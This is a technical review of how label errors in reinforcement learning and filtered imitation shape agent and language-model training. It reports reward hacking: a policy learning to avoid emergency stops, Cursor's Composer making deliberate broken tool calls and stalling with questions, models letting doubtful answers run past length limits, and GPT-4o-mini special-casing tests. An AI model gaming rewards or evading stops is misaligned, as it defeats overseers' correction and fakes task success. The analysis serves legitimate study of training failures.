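Gymnasium's separate signals for termination and truncation let a training program make this correction. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the car should drive flat out, even if it would crash just after the finish line. If it is a truncation, the car should drive as though the race continued. Either signal can be correct, depending on what the designer wants.

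### Emergency stops

Pardo and colleagues extend their remedy to every ending that the environment did not cause. One such ending is a supervisor pressing a robot's emergency stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies how to improve an existing policy from these stops, normally with a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise.

In one test, on a simulated spacecraft landing, the researchers set the reward for stops to zero as well, so the policy had no reason to change. When the software recorded each stop as a termination, the policy still learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. A terminated episode yields no further reward, and they found that this loss outweighed the term meant to keep the policy close to its original behaviour. They fix this by recording the stop as a truncation, so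 that the target keeps γV(s′). The supervisor in these experiments was a program, but the effect comes from how the stop is recorded and doesn't depend on whether a program or a person makes it.

Avoiding stops is also a poor substitute for doing the task. When the supervisor stopped the craft for descending too fast near the ground, a method optimised only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

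Mistaken stops do more harm than missed ones, because a stop also removes the rest of the episode from the data. The researchers' method still landed successfully 95% of the time after training with a supervisor that missed 99% of the steps where it should have stopped the episode. Its success rate fell to 61% when a typical successful run had a 99% chance of being stopped needlessly.

### Resignation

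AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, resigned clearly lost games to save computing time. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, the program searched ahead before each move and resigned if the values of both the current position and the best available continuation fell below a threshold. Every position in the game then received a label of +1 or −1 according to which side had won, and the network trained on these labels to predict winners.

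The program's estimate therefore determined some of the labels it was trained on. If the network undervalues a certain kind of position, the program resigns there and the game is labelled a loss. That loss then counts as evidence that the position was bad, even though the game was never played to the end.

Silver and colleagues guarded against this by disabling resignation in 10% of the self-play games and measuring how often the program would have resigned a game that it went on to win. The system automatically set the resignation threshold to keep the share of such cases below 5%. The paper calls these cases false positives, but in this report's terms they are false negatives, since a game that the program could have won counts as a failure. Each round of training used 25,000 games, so about 2,500 served as a check.

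The exemption covers whole games from the start, so an exempt game continues even if the program judges its position hopeless. Developers can audit other labelling rules in the same way. However, the check only measures whether the current program would have beaten itself, so it still counts a resignation as correct when only a stronger player could have saved the position. The paper presents the 5% ceiling as a design choice, not as the result of an experiment on how many wrongful resignations training can tolerate.

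### Discarded episodes

In reinforcement learning, leaving an episode out of training still labels it in effect. Exclusion has the same direct effect as an advantage of zero, which is a better outcome for the agent than a penalty.

Cursor had this problem with its Composer model, which calls tools to read files and run commands. Jackson and colleagues report that the company originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never brought a negative reward.

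Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. Trying is worth

0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

on average, while a broken call is worth 0. Trying pays only if the chance of success is above 50%, so the policy learns to abandon the tasks on which it most needs practice. Scoring failures as 0 instead of −1 would not necessarily help. If the training method subtracts an average reward of, say, 0.5 across all tasks, trying is worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is still worse than being dropped.

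Jackson and colleagues write that Composer made broken calls deliberately, but as with other exploitable errors, the behaviour can develop without intent. Accidental broken calls on hard tasks escape the penalty that ordinary failures receive, so training makes them more common.

Excluding episodes also distorts the measured success rate. In the invented example, the rule accepts 33 of 100 episodes. If the software dropped 30 of the rejected failures because they contained a broken call, the rule would accept 33 of the remaining 70, and the measured success rate would rise from 33% to 47% without any change in the agent.

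Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. With the rewards above, a broken call then earns a reward of −1, so trying is the better choice even with a 20% chance of success.

Composer also found a second loophole, which involved no discarded data. Part of its reward came from the edits it made to the user's code, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it didn't write could not lower its reward. This is harder to fix with a flat penalty, because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request. But nothing in the reward function made asking less attractive than editing, and the rate of edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the function to stabilise the behaviour. The account doesn't explain what the change was. The agent's choice between asking and editing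 determined whether there was any outcome to label, which matters more as retraining continues over many rounds.

The evidence from Cursor is first-hand, but it comes from a short company article that gives no figures for how common the broken calls were or how well the fix worked.

Other developers still use similar exclusions. *VeriGraph* (2026), on agents that analyse data, removes an episode from the update if the agent submitted no answer in time or made no successful tool call. This is meant to stop the policy from learning from its own malformed output early in training. *PyVision-RL* (2026) drops episodes with broken code, timeouts or runtime failures because they can crash the training run. Both rules protect training, but they also let an agent avoid a bad score by failing in a way that gets the episode excluded. A developer who uses them should at least track whether the share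 of excluded episodes rises, and on which tasks.

*SearchArt* (2026), on training search agents, penalises redundant tool use directly instead of excluding all over-long episodes. An automatic analysis had shown that many of these episodes came from repetitive, unproductive searching, not from faults in the environment. This approach also kept the long episodes that contained useful work.

Software can also exclude episodes for reasons unrelated to their quality. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a command-line terminal, describes a scheduler that launches more attempts than it needs, accepts the first full batch to finish, and cancels the rest. In one measured step it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts, or about 9%. Completion time depends on the kind of task, its difficulty and the agent's behaviour, so this procedure can favour quick tasks. Shuffling the starting order doesn't fix this, because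 the slow attempts still finish last. The loss was easy to miss because the count of completed batches looked normal.

Some training methods save computing time by dropping episodes after seeing their rewards. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the remaining episodes are no longer a representative sample of what the policy does. This matters little if the dropped episodes had advantages close to zero, and more if they were informative. The survey recommends testing a selection rule by comparing it with dropping the same number of episodes at random.

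### Answers that run past the length limit

The software cuts off a language model's response when it reaches a limit on the number of tokens (word fragments). The rule usually scores a cut-off response as a failure because there is no final answer to check. The widely used group-based training methods have no value estimate to replace the missing ending, as V(s′) does for a robot. The developer therefore either accepts the failing score or "masks" the response, which means excluding it from the update.

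*DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly published training system, argues for masking truncated answers, because penalising sound reasoning merely for being long may mislead the model about whether the reasoning was valid. Masking these answers made training considerably more stable and improved results on competition mathematics. As a compromise, the system also offers a penalty that depends on the length of the answer.

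The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its starting point is a simple identity:

training accuracy = share of answers that finish × accuracy of the finished answers

A policy can raise the left side by improving either factor. At the start of training, roughly 40% of answers exceeded the limit of about 8,000 tokens. When truncated answers counted as failures, training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps because the policy wrote shorter answers, even though the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. The accuracy of finished answers began to improve only later.

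Full masking reversed the pattern. Finished answers became more accurate, but the share of truncated answers rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, which the report calls a form of reward hacking. This closely resembles Composer's broken calls. When truncated answers don't count, a policy can raise the accuracy of its finished answers by letting the doubtful ones run past the limit.

Neither treatment gave better accuracy when the developers tested the models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Scoring truncated answers as failures did make the model use tokens more efficiently. In one model, training at the short limit cut the average answer from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens at comparable accuracy, and the model could still learn to write longer answers in later stages. The developers therefore did not mask truncated answers in their final recipe.

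*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared the two treatments at four successive limits:

| Limit (tokens) | Effect of masking truncated answers |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Clear benefit |
| 16,000 | Smaller benefit |
| 24,000 | Almost none |
| 32,000 | Harmful |

At the 32,000-token limit, the model trained without masking scored 1.2 to 2.9 points higher on four tests of mathematics and programming. It still scored higher when both models had 64,000 tokens, though by smaller margins on the mathematics tests, so its advantage did not come only from fitting its answers into a tight limit.

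The most likely explanation is that a longer limit changes which answers are truncated. At 8,000 tokens, about 30% of that model's answers initially exceeded the limit, and many of them may have been on the way to a correct result. If so, a failing score was often a false negative. With a longer limit, most sound answers finish, and those still cut off would mostly never have reached an answer. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, supports this explanation. It also found a large benefit from masking at 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000, where the truncated answers were more often repetitive or endless. Failure is the correct label for such answers, and masking them removes a useful penalty.

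If this is right, a developer should mask only the truncated answers that might have succeeded. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tested such a rule on models that write code. The rule masks a truncated answer only if the answer also meets other conditions, such as not repeating itself. Masking every truncated answer made performance rise quickly and then decline. Training with the selective rule was more stable and ended with higher performance than masking all truncated answers or none.

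The Skywork and AceReason-Nemotron teams disagree about masking at the same limit of 8,000 tokens, so the size of the limit does not explain everything. Both teams tested their models with room for about 32,000 tokens, so test conditions don't explain the disagreement either. The teams started from different models, which may account for part of it. The Skywork team, which saw no difference in accuracy, also counted shorter answers as a reason not to mask. As with the robots, the right label also depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If users will run the model under the same limit, an unfinished answer is a real failure, however good the reasoning was.

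## Imitating the episodes that a rule accepts

Filtered imitation is the simplest way to learn from a batch of episodes that a rule has labelled. The developer discards the rejected episodes, fine-tunes a model on the rest, and repeats this with new episodes from the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning can also use the rejected episodes, by training the model to make them less likely.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied this loop to a language model's reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering each question, and the rule kept the reasoning if the answer matched the key. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, describe rejection-sampling fine-tuning, another early method, as a single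 round of the loop. Their own method, ReST-EM, runs several rounds and samples many solutions per problem. It beat fine-tuning on human-written solutions in mathematics and programming, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. STaR is still a common baseline, including in *EpiCaR* (2026), which notes that it often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

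Zelikman and colleagues assumed that reasoning which leads to a right answer is better than reasoning which leads to a wrong one. This is often true, but the test had five options per question, so a blind guess would pass the rule one time in five. When the model got a question wrong, they also showed it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and then removed the hint from the training example. A right answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning if the model has already seen it. When Singh and colleagues tried this step in early experiments, it produced many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning.

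### What one round does

Suppose fine-tuning works perfectly, so that the new policy produces each kind of behaviour exactly as often as it appears among the accepted episodes. Then

new share = old share × acceptance rate ÷ average acceptance rate

The average acceptance rate is the measured success of the old policy, and dividing by it makes the new shares add up to 1. Singh and colleagues derive a more general form of this formula, with a reward in place of the acceptance rate.

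In the invented example, 50% of episodes are honest successes, 5% use the shortcut and 45% are ordinary failures. The rule accepts 56% of the honest successes, 80% of the shortcut episodes and about 2% of the ordinary failures. These accepted episodes make up 28%, 4% and 0.9% of all episodes, or 32.9% in total. The accepted set is therefore 85% honest successes, 12% shortcut episodes and 3% ordinary failures. One round of training on it raises true success from 50% to 85%, even though the rule is badly biased.

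The new policy copies the accepted episodes, and 28 of those 33 (85%) were genuine successes, so its success rate equals the rule's precision on the old policy. A rule with high precision therefore gives a good first round, even if some of its errors are exploitable.

A behaviour becomes more common only if the rule accepts it more often than average. Honest successes became more common in the first round because the rule accepted 56% of them, compared with 33% of all episodes. The new policy's average acceptance rate is 57%, so honest successes start to become less common in the next round.

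### Ten rounds of the example

The table repeats the calculation with fresh episodes from each new policy.

| Rounds of training | Honest success | Shortcut | Ordinary failure | Measured success | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 33% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 85% | 12% | 3% | 57% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 0.1% | 60% | −0.24 |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 0% | 61% | −0.24 |
| 5 | 63% | 37% | 0% | 65% | −0.24 |
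| 7 | 45% | 55% | 0% | 69% | −0.24 |
| 10 | 22% | 78% | 0% | 75% | −0.24 |

The first round removes nearly all the ordinary failures, because the rule rarely accepts them. After that, almost all the remaining episodes are honest successes or shortcuts. The rule accepts 80% of shortcuts but only 56% of honest successes, so each round multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to honest successes by 0.80 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.43. True success peaks after one round and is below its starting point by the seventh, while measured success rises every round.

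J turns negative after one round, although the rule has not changed. J compares successes with failures as a group, and training has changed the mix of failures in that group. At first nine in ten failures were ordinary, but after one round four in five are shortcuts.

The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Fine-tuning reproduces the accepted episodes exactly.
- Every round uses fresh episodes. Filtering the first batch again would select the same episodes and leave true success at 85%.
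- The developer never repairs the rule.
- The shortcut is available, and works equally well, on every task.

Real training departs from all of these assumptions. For example, Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both restart from the original model in each round. The starting point would make no difference if fitting were perfect, but when fitting is imperfect, restarting probably slows the drift. The table therefore shows the direction of the drift and is not a forecast. Whether a real loop settles at such an end point is a question for convergence theorems.

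A rarer shortcut takes longer to overtake the genuine successes. If it began as one episode in 10,000, it would do so in the 24th round. If the policy never produced it, its share would stay at zero, because filtered imitation can only select from what the policy already does.

The rule's strictness is also part of the problem. If it still accepted 80% of the shortcuts but accepted 90% of the honest successes, the shortcut would become less common every round, and the true success rate would reach 97% after ten rounds. Accepting more honest successes can therefore protect against an exploitable error in the rule, even if nobody has found the error.

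Random error can't produce this reversal if J is positive, because a behaviour that succeeds more often then always has a higher acceptance rate. Random error only slows the selection of good behaviour. If the invented rule accepted 10% of every kind of failure, true success would rise from 50% to 85%, 97% and 99% over three rounds. The biased rule gives the same first-round result, so a developer who measured true success after one round would not see the difference.

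### What success conditioning guarantees

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what filtered imitation achieves when an episode has many steps. A success-conditioned policy chooses each action as often as the old policy chose it in the same situation, counting only episodes that ended in success. Russo proves that, in every situation, the expected relative gain from choosing the next action this way is

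relative gain = variance of the actions' success rates ÷ (average success rate)²

where the old policy's own frequencies weight the actions. Since the right-hand side can't be negative, the new policy can't do worse than the old one. The proof requires that success is a yes-or-no matter, that it is possible from every situation the agent can reach, and that the new policy fits the successful episodes exactly. It does not deal with small datasets or imperfect fitting, except for one bound on the resulting loss.

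The method fails by changing the policy too little. In Russo's example, a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement.

This guarantee applies to whatever the label measures. In the invented example, the formula gives a relative gain of 75% in the first round, raising measured success from 33% to 57%. Measured success keeps rising, as the theorem requires, while true success falls.

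Russo also analyses proxy labels, which stand in for the real objective. At each step, the true gain from using a proxy label is the gain from a faithful label multiplied by two factors. The first is how much more sharply the proxy distinguishes between actions, and the second is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the proxy and their true advantages. If the correlation is negative, the update makes the policy worse at that step.

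In the invented example, where each behaviour either always succeeds or always fails, the correlation has the same sign as J. With *p* for true success, one round changes it by

change in true success = *p* × (1 − *p*) × J ÷ measured success

This gives +0.35 in the first round and −0.02 in the second, as in the table. A biased rule therefore still helps as long as J is positive for the policy currently producing the episodes.

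A proxy can even work better than a faithful label. Russo describes 100 options with payoffs between 0 and 1. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. If "success" means a payoff above a fairly high threshold, the reliable option passes far more often than the others, and the policy improves faster than with a faithful label. But the policy gets worse if the threshold is so high that the reliable option seldom reaches it while the others sometimes do.

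### Luck

Even when every label is correct, filtered imitation can credit a bad choice that happened to turn out well, because options with volatile outcomes sometimes pass the rule by luck.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with three actions, each of which the original policy takes a third of the time. One is safe and always pays 1. The other two are gambles. The milder gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Now keep only the episodes that paid 1. Two-thirds of them used the safe action and one-third used the mild gamble, so a policy that imitates them earns on average

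−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17

when it could have earned 1 every time. Nothing is wrong with the labels, since all these episodes did pay 1. The trouble is that the training data include the gamble only when it won, which makes it look as reliable as the safe action. Collecting more episodes from the same policy doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

Russo's theorem still holds. The chance of earning exactly 1 rises from 50% to 83%, but the label doesn't depend on how large the losses are.

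More rounds of collecting episodes and retraining would help in this case. The gamble wins half as often as the safe action, so its share falls from a third to a fifth and then a ninth. More rounds don't help if the criterion favours the gamble. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that has a 1% chance of paying 100 with one that always pays 10. If the developer keeps only the episodes with the highest payoff, they all contain the gamble, and a policy trained on them earns 1 on average instead of 10.

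One response is to label episodes by what their actions usually lead to. Paster and colleagues prove that imitating the episodes with a given outcome reliably reproduces that outcome only if knowing the outcome would not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. Their method, ESPER, learns to group episodes so that an episode's group does not help predict chance events. It then labels each episode with its group's average return, so winning and losing gambles get the same low label. The table compares ESPER with a policy that conditions on each episode's own return. The highest possible score is 1.

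| Task | Own return | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER does not account for chance in the rewards, and that its policy may blend two quite different behaviours if they have the same average return. In their alternative, the policy conditions on a learned summary of the episode's future, which is constrained to exclude anything that reveals a chance event. The method then uses a separate value estimate to select the most promising summary.

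How much luck matters for language-model agents depends on the environment. Writing text involves no outside chance, because each word the model picks is added to the page, and Russo shows that luck then causes no loss when the imitating model is deployed. An agent that edits a fixed codebase is close to this case. An agent that deals with customers or live websites faces more outside chance, and some of its accepted episodes will be ones where the customer was easy to please.

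### Changing the goal of a failed episode

Filtered imitation discards most of its data when the agent usually fails. Hindsight relabelling keeps a failed episode but changes its stated goal to what the agent achieved. For example, an agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet may instead put a mug in the fridge. The same actions would have succeeded if the instruction had been to put a mug in the fridge.

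Relabelling introduces its own bias, because how often a goal appears in the data depends on how often the agent reaches it by accident, not on how often users ask for it. Easy goals are therefore over-represented. Luck also remains a problem, since actions that reached a goal by accident may not reach it again without the same luck.

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested relabelling on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. After each attempt, a 70-billion-parameter model read the episode and listed every goal the agent had achieved along the way, even when the episode was successful. The agent then trained on these relabelled episodes together with correct demonstrations. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and PlanCraft, a crafting game, and average scores out of 100 on WebShop, a simulated shop.

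| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 82.1 | 78.4 | 70.0 | 63.8 |
| Imitating the agent's own successes | 84.3 | 76.9 | 56.3 | 58.4 |
| Demonstrations and relabelled episodes | 93.6 | 97.8 | 75.1 | 67.0 |

Ordinary filtered imitation gave no overall benefit here, while relabelling helped in every environment. Relabelling helped most in ALFWorld, where an agent can achieve many different goals in one episode. The gain was small in WebShop, where each episode ends with a single purchase.

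Li and colleagues found the expected bias when they trained an agent with only 800 demonstrations. The most common relabelled goal was putting one object somewhere. It appeared about twice as often as putting two objects somewhere, although the two were about equally common in the demonstrations. The agent succeeded every time on the one-object tasks and did noticeably worse on the two-object ones. Tasks that involved examining an object made up less than 5% of the relabelled data and had the lowest success rate, 55%. These tasks were also the rarest in the demonstrations, so relabelling may not be the only cause.

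Li and colleagues use two safeguards. The first gives each relabelled episode a sampling weight:

weight = (relevant actions ÷ all actions)^0.8 × relevant actions

An episode with 12 actions, all relevant to the new goal, gets a weight of 12. An episode with 4 actions, all relevant, gets 4, and one with 10 actions, of which 4 are relevant, gets about 1.9. Longer solutions and more direct ones therefore count for more. Without this weighting, success in new rooms fell by 4 to 8 points, depending on the number of demonstrations, but it barely changed in familiar rooms.

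The second safeguard excludes irrelevant actions from the training signal, so the agent sees them but doesn't learn to imitate them. This mattered most for the weakest agent. With 800 demonstrations, success in new rooms was 83.6% with the exclusion and 58.2% without it. An agent with no relabelled data reached 55.2%, so almost all the benefit of relabelling depended on the exclusion.

The relabelling model also makes mistakes. Li and colleagues checked 200 of its labels by hand and found 20 wrong. In one, the agent cooled a tomato using the fridge but never put it inside, and the model labelled the episode "put a cool tomato in fridge". If the model tends to label a familiar sequence as complete when its last step is missing, such errors are systematic, and training on them teaches the agent to stop one step early.

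*AgentHER* applies relabelling to web and tool-use tasks and is stricter about what it accepts. It discards episodes with serious reasoning errors or invented observations. One model then writes a new goal, which must be based on what the agent observed rather than what it claimed, and a second model from a different developer must agree that the episode achieves it. Human annotators rated as invalid 5.9% of the web relabellings accepted by a single judge (about 10 of 169) and 2.9% of those accepted by two judges (about 4 of 137). Chance could explain this difference, although the tool-use tasks showed a similar one.

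Across four models, this procedure beat fine-tuning on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 points. The ablations suggest that correct relabelling accounts for only part of that. For one 7-billion-parameter model on held-out web tasks, the results were:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Accepted episodes only | 17.8% |
| With failed episodes given random goals | 20.4% |
| With relabelled episodes, imitation only | 24.0% |
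| With relabelled episodes and preference training | 26.5% |

Preference training also teaches the model which of two goals fits an episode. This training contributed 2.5 points of the 8.7-point gain, and the success-only baseline did not include it. Even random goals gave a small improvement, perhaps because the model saw more examples of how to operate the tools.

*AgentHER* also examines whether relabelling concentrates on common goals. The relabelled goals covered 14 of 18 task types, compared with 11 for the original successes, and three rare types appeared only after relabelling. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't count how often each type appears, so the result does not rule out the imbalance that Li and colleagues found. Repeating the procedure over three rounds gave 26.5%, 27.9% and 28.2%. The share of failures that could be relabelled fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. The paper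 attributes this to the agent improving, so that its remaining failures are harder to reuse.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a more direct check. After a language model has reworded the task to fit a failed episode, the agent attempts the reworded task from scratch. About half of the failed episodes led to a passing one this way, and the system used the passing episodes to write instructions for the agent's memory. Running a new attempt takes more work than asking a judge, but it also gives some evidence that the agent can reach the goal on purpose.

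### Habits inside accepted episodes

A success label applies to a whole episode, so a model trained to imitate successful episodes learns to copy every action in them, including the pointless ones. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, found a clear case when they fine-tuned a Llama model on 4,440 winning walkthroughs of a text game about cooking a meal. Whenever a walkthrough went through a doorway with a door, it included a command to open the door, even if it was already open. On the test games, the original model tried to open an already open door 15 times, compared with 909 times for the fine-tuned model.

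This training raised the completion rate on test games, the usual measure of success, from 17% to 59%. The wasted commands did not stop the agent from winning, so a label based on the result could not reveal them. After further reinforcement learning, in which the agent also judged each of its own actions, the number of wasted commands fell to 665.

The walkthroughs came with the game, whereas an agent that imitates only its own episodes would not pick up a habit it never had. By the selection formula, filtering does not change how common a habit is if the habit is unrelated to acceptance. But a useless habit can spread if it is more common in successful episodes. Suppose that, in the invented example, half of the honest successes and a tenth of the ordinary failures include an unnecessary command. One round would raise the share of episodes with this command from 30% to 43%.

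The same mechanism can spread something worse than a wasted command. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, asked whether a model could learn to cheat from examples that contained no cheating. They used short programming problems in which one of the tests shown to the model was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, and the researchers counted this as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

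1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini attempted the problems with an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It hacked in 28% of its attempts.
2. The researchers removed every hack, using a language model as a judge and then inspecting the data by hand. They kept 146 examples, all with honest programs.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the instruction removed.

The fine-tuned model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, hacking decreased, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

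The reasoning that came before the programs probably explains this. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In some examples, the model considered working around the incorrect test but decided against it. The filter checked only the final program, so this reasoning stayed in the training data. The instruction that had prompted it did not, so the model learned to think about passing the tests without being told to.

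Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the examples to find out whether the examples carried a hidden trait that only the same model could pick up. After this training, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But all of them hacked more than they did after training with the instruction left in, so the effect does not depend entirely on the examples coming from the model being trained. Training on the programs without the reasoning would have tested the explanation more directly, but the researchers did not do this.

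They also report that the honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. One reader objected that the comparison is unfair because only the ordinary training kept the instruction to special-case, so that model may have learned to hack only when told to.

The study is small and covers one kind of task, and Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But developers commonly use the same procedure when they collect episodes with extra guidance and delete the guidance before training, as Zelikman and colleagues did with their hints. Azarbal and others have since used the effect in the opposite direction, by collecting episodes with instructions that discourage misbehaviour and then training on those episodes with more permissive instructions.

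## Reinforcement learning from wrong labels

In filtered imitation, a wrong rejection only wastes a good episode. In reinforcement learning, it trains the policy away from something it did right.

### One group of eight

The most common method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares several attempts at the same task, each with a label of 1 or 0, using this formula:

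advantage = (its label − the group's average label) ÷ standard deviation of the group's labels

Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an episode in proportion to the episode's advantage.

Suppose the policy attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, but the rule rejects one of the successes and accepts one of the failures.

| Episodes | True outcome | Label | Advantage | Advantage with correct labels |
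|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 1 | Success | 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 | Failure | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 5 | Failure | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The average label is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. An accepted episode gets 0.75 ÷ 0.43 = 1.73, and a rejected one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43 = −0.58. Training reinforces the accepted failure as strongly as the accepted success and discourages the rejected success as strongly as the rejected failures.

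If the rule had rejected both successes, the accepted failure would have been the only accepted episode in the group, with an advantage of +2.65. Training therefore reinforces false positives most strongly on tasks where the rule accepts almost no other episodes.

The two successes in the group still have a higher average advantage (+0.58) than the six failures (−0.19), a gap of 0.77. With correct labels the gap would be 2.31. The rule accepts half of the successes and a sixth of the failures in this group, so J is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, which is also the ratio of the smaller gap to the larger.

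### Why random errors mostly slow learning

This holds in general for random errors, which multiply the correct signal by J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ, so the expected gap between successes and failures is J ÷ σ.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this gap does over a whole training run. In the simplest case, where an attempt is either good or bad and *f* is the share of bad ones,

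rate of change of *f* = −(learning rate) × (J ÷ σ) × *f*² × (1 − *f*)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is positive, failures die out.
- If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving.
- If J is negative, failures take over.

The formula also gives a rate of zero when *f* is 1, because a policy that never succeeds at a task produces nothing for training to reinforce.

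As long as J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a rule with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem, while randomly flipping the test suites' results. The table shows success on separate problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs per setting.

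| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Success | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction changed where the theory predicts, and even a slightly negative J destroyed the model's ability. All the runs stopped after the same number of steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one.

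False positives also did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this with how quickly the last failures disappear late in training, but their formula for that stage predicts that the rule without false negatives does better, and here it did worse. The standard deviation explains the result better. The untrained model solved about 13% of the problems. A rule that accepts every success and 70% of failures accepts about 74% of attempts, so σ = 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. A rule that accepts 30% of successes and no failures accepts only 4% of attempts, so σ = 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. By this calculation, false positives do more damage until the policy succeeds more than half the time, after which false negatives do more.

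Real training often has a fixed budget of steps and a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. Either can turn a delay into a permanent loss. Rad and colleagues show that with the KL penalty, the share of failures settles at an intermediate level that depends on J, so more training can't lower it.

How much random error a policy tolerates also depends on the model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped every label on a random share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions flipped, a Qwen model rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct labels. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level, where J was 0.4. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, random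 flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

### Where J stops being a guide

The theory assumes that the rule treats all failures alike, but in the invented example the rule accepts the shortcut more often than honest success. If every task had the example's mixture of episodes, the average advantages would be about +1.0 for the shortcut, +0.5 for an honest success and −0.7 for an ordinary failure. Training would therefore reinforce the shortcut most, even though J is well above zero, at 0.46. As with filtered imitation, J turns negative once no ordinary failures remain.

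Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors of this kind under controlled conditions. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of 500 training steps used 64 new questions with four attempts at each. The researchers started from a perfect rule, added one of these errors at a time, and followed true success throughout:

- Random errors: the rule flipped 20% or 50% of its verdicts on failures or on successes.
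- Format errors: it rejected correct answers that contained a certain LaTeX symbol, or those that lacked it.
- Language errors: it rejected correct answers written in English.
- Tolerance errors: it accepted wrong answers within 10%, or within 100%, of the right one.
- Keyword errors: it accepted any answer that contained a particular word, such as "Certainly" or "python".

The table shows how often a single attempt was correct on 500 new questions after training.

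| Error in the rule | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of failures at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of successes at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the LaTeX symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

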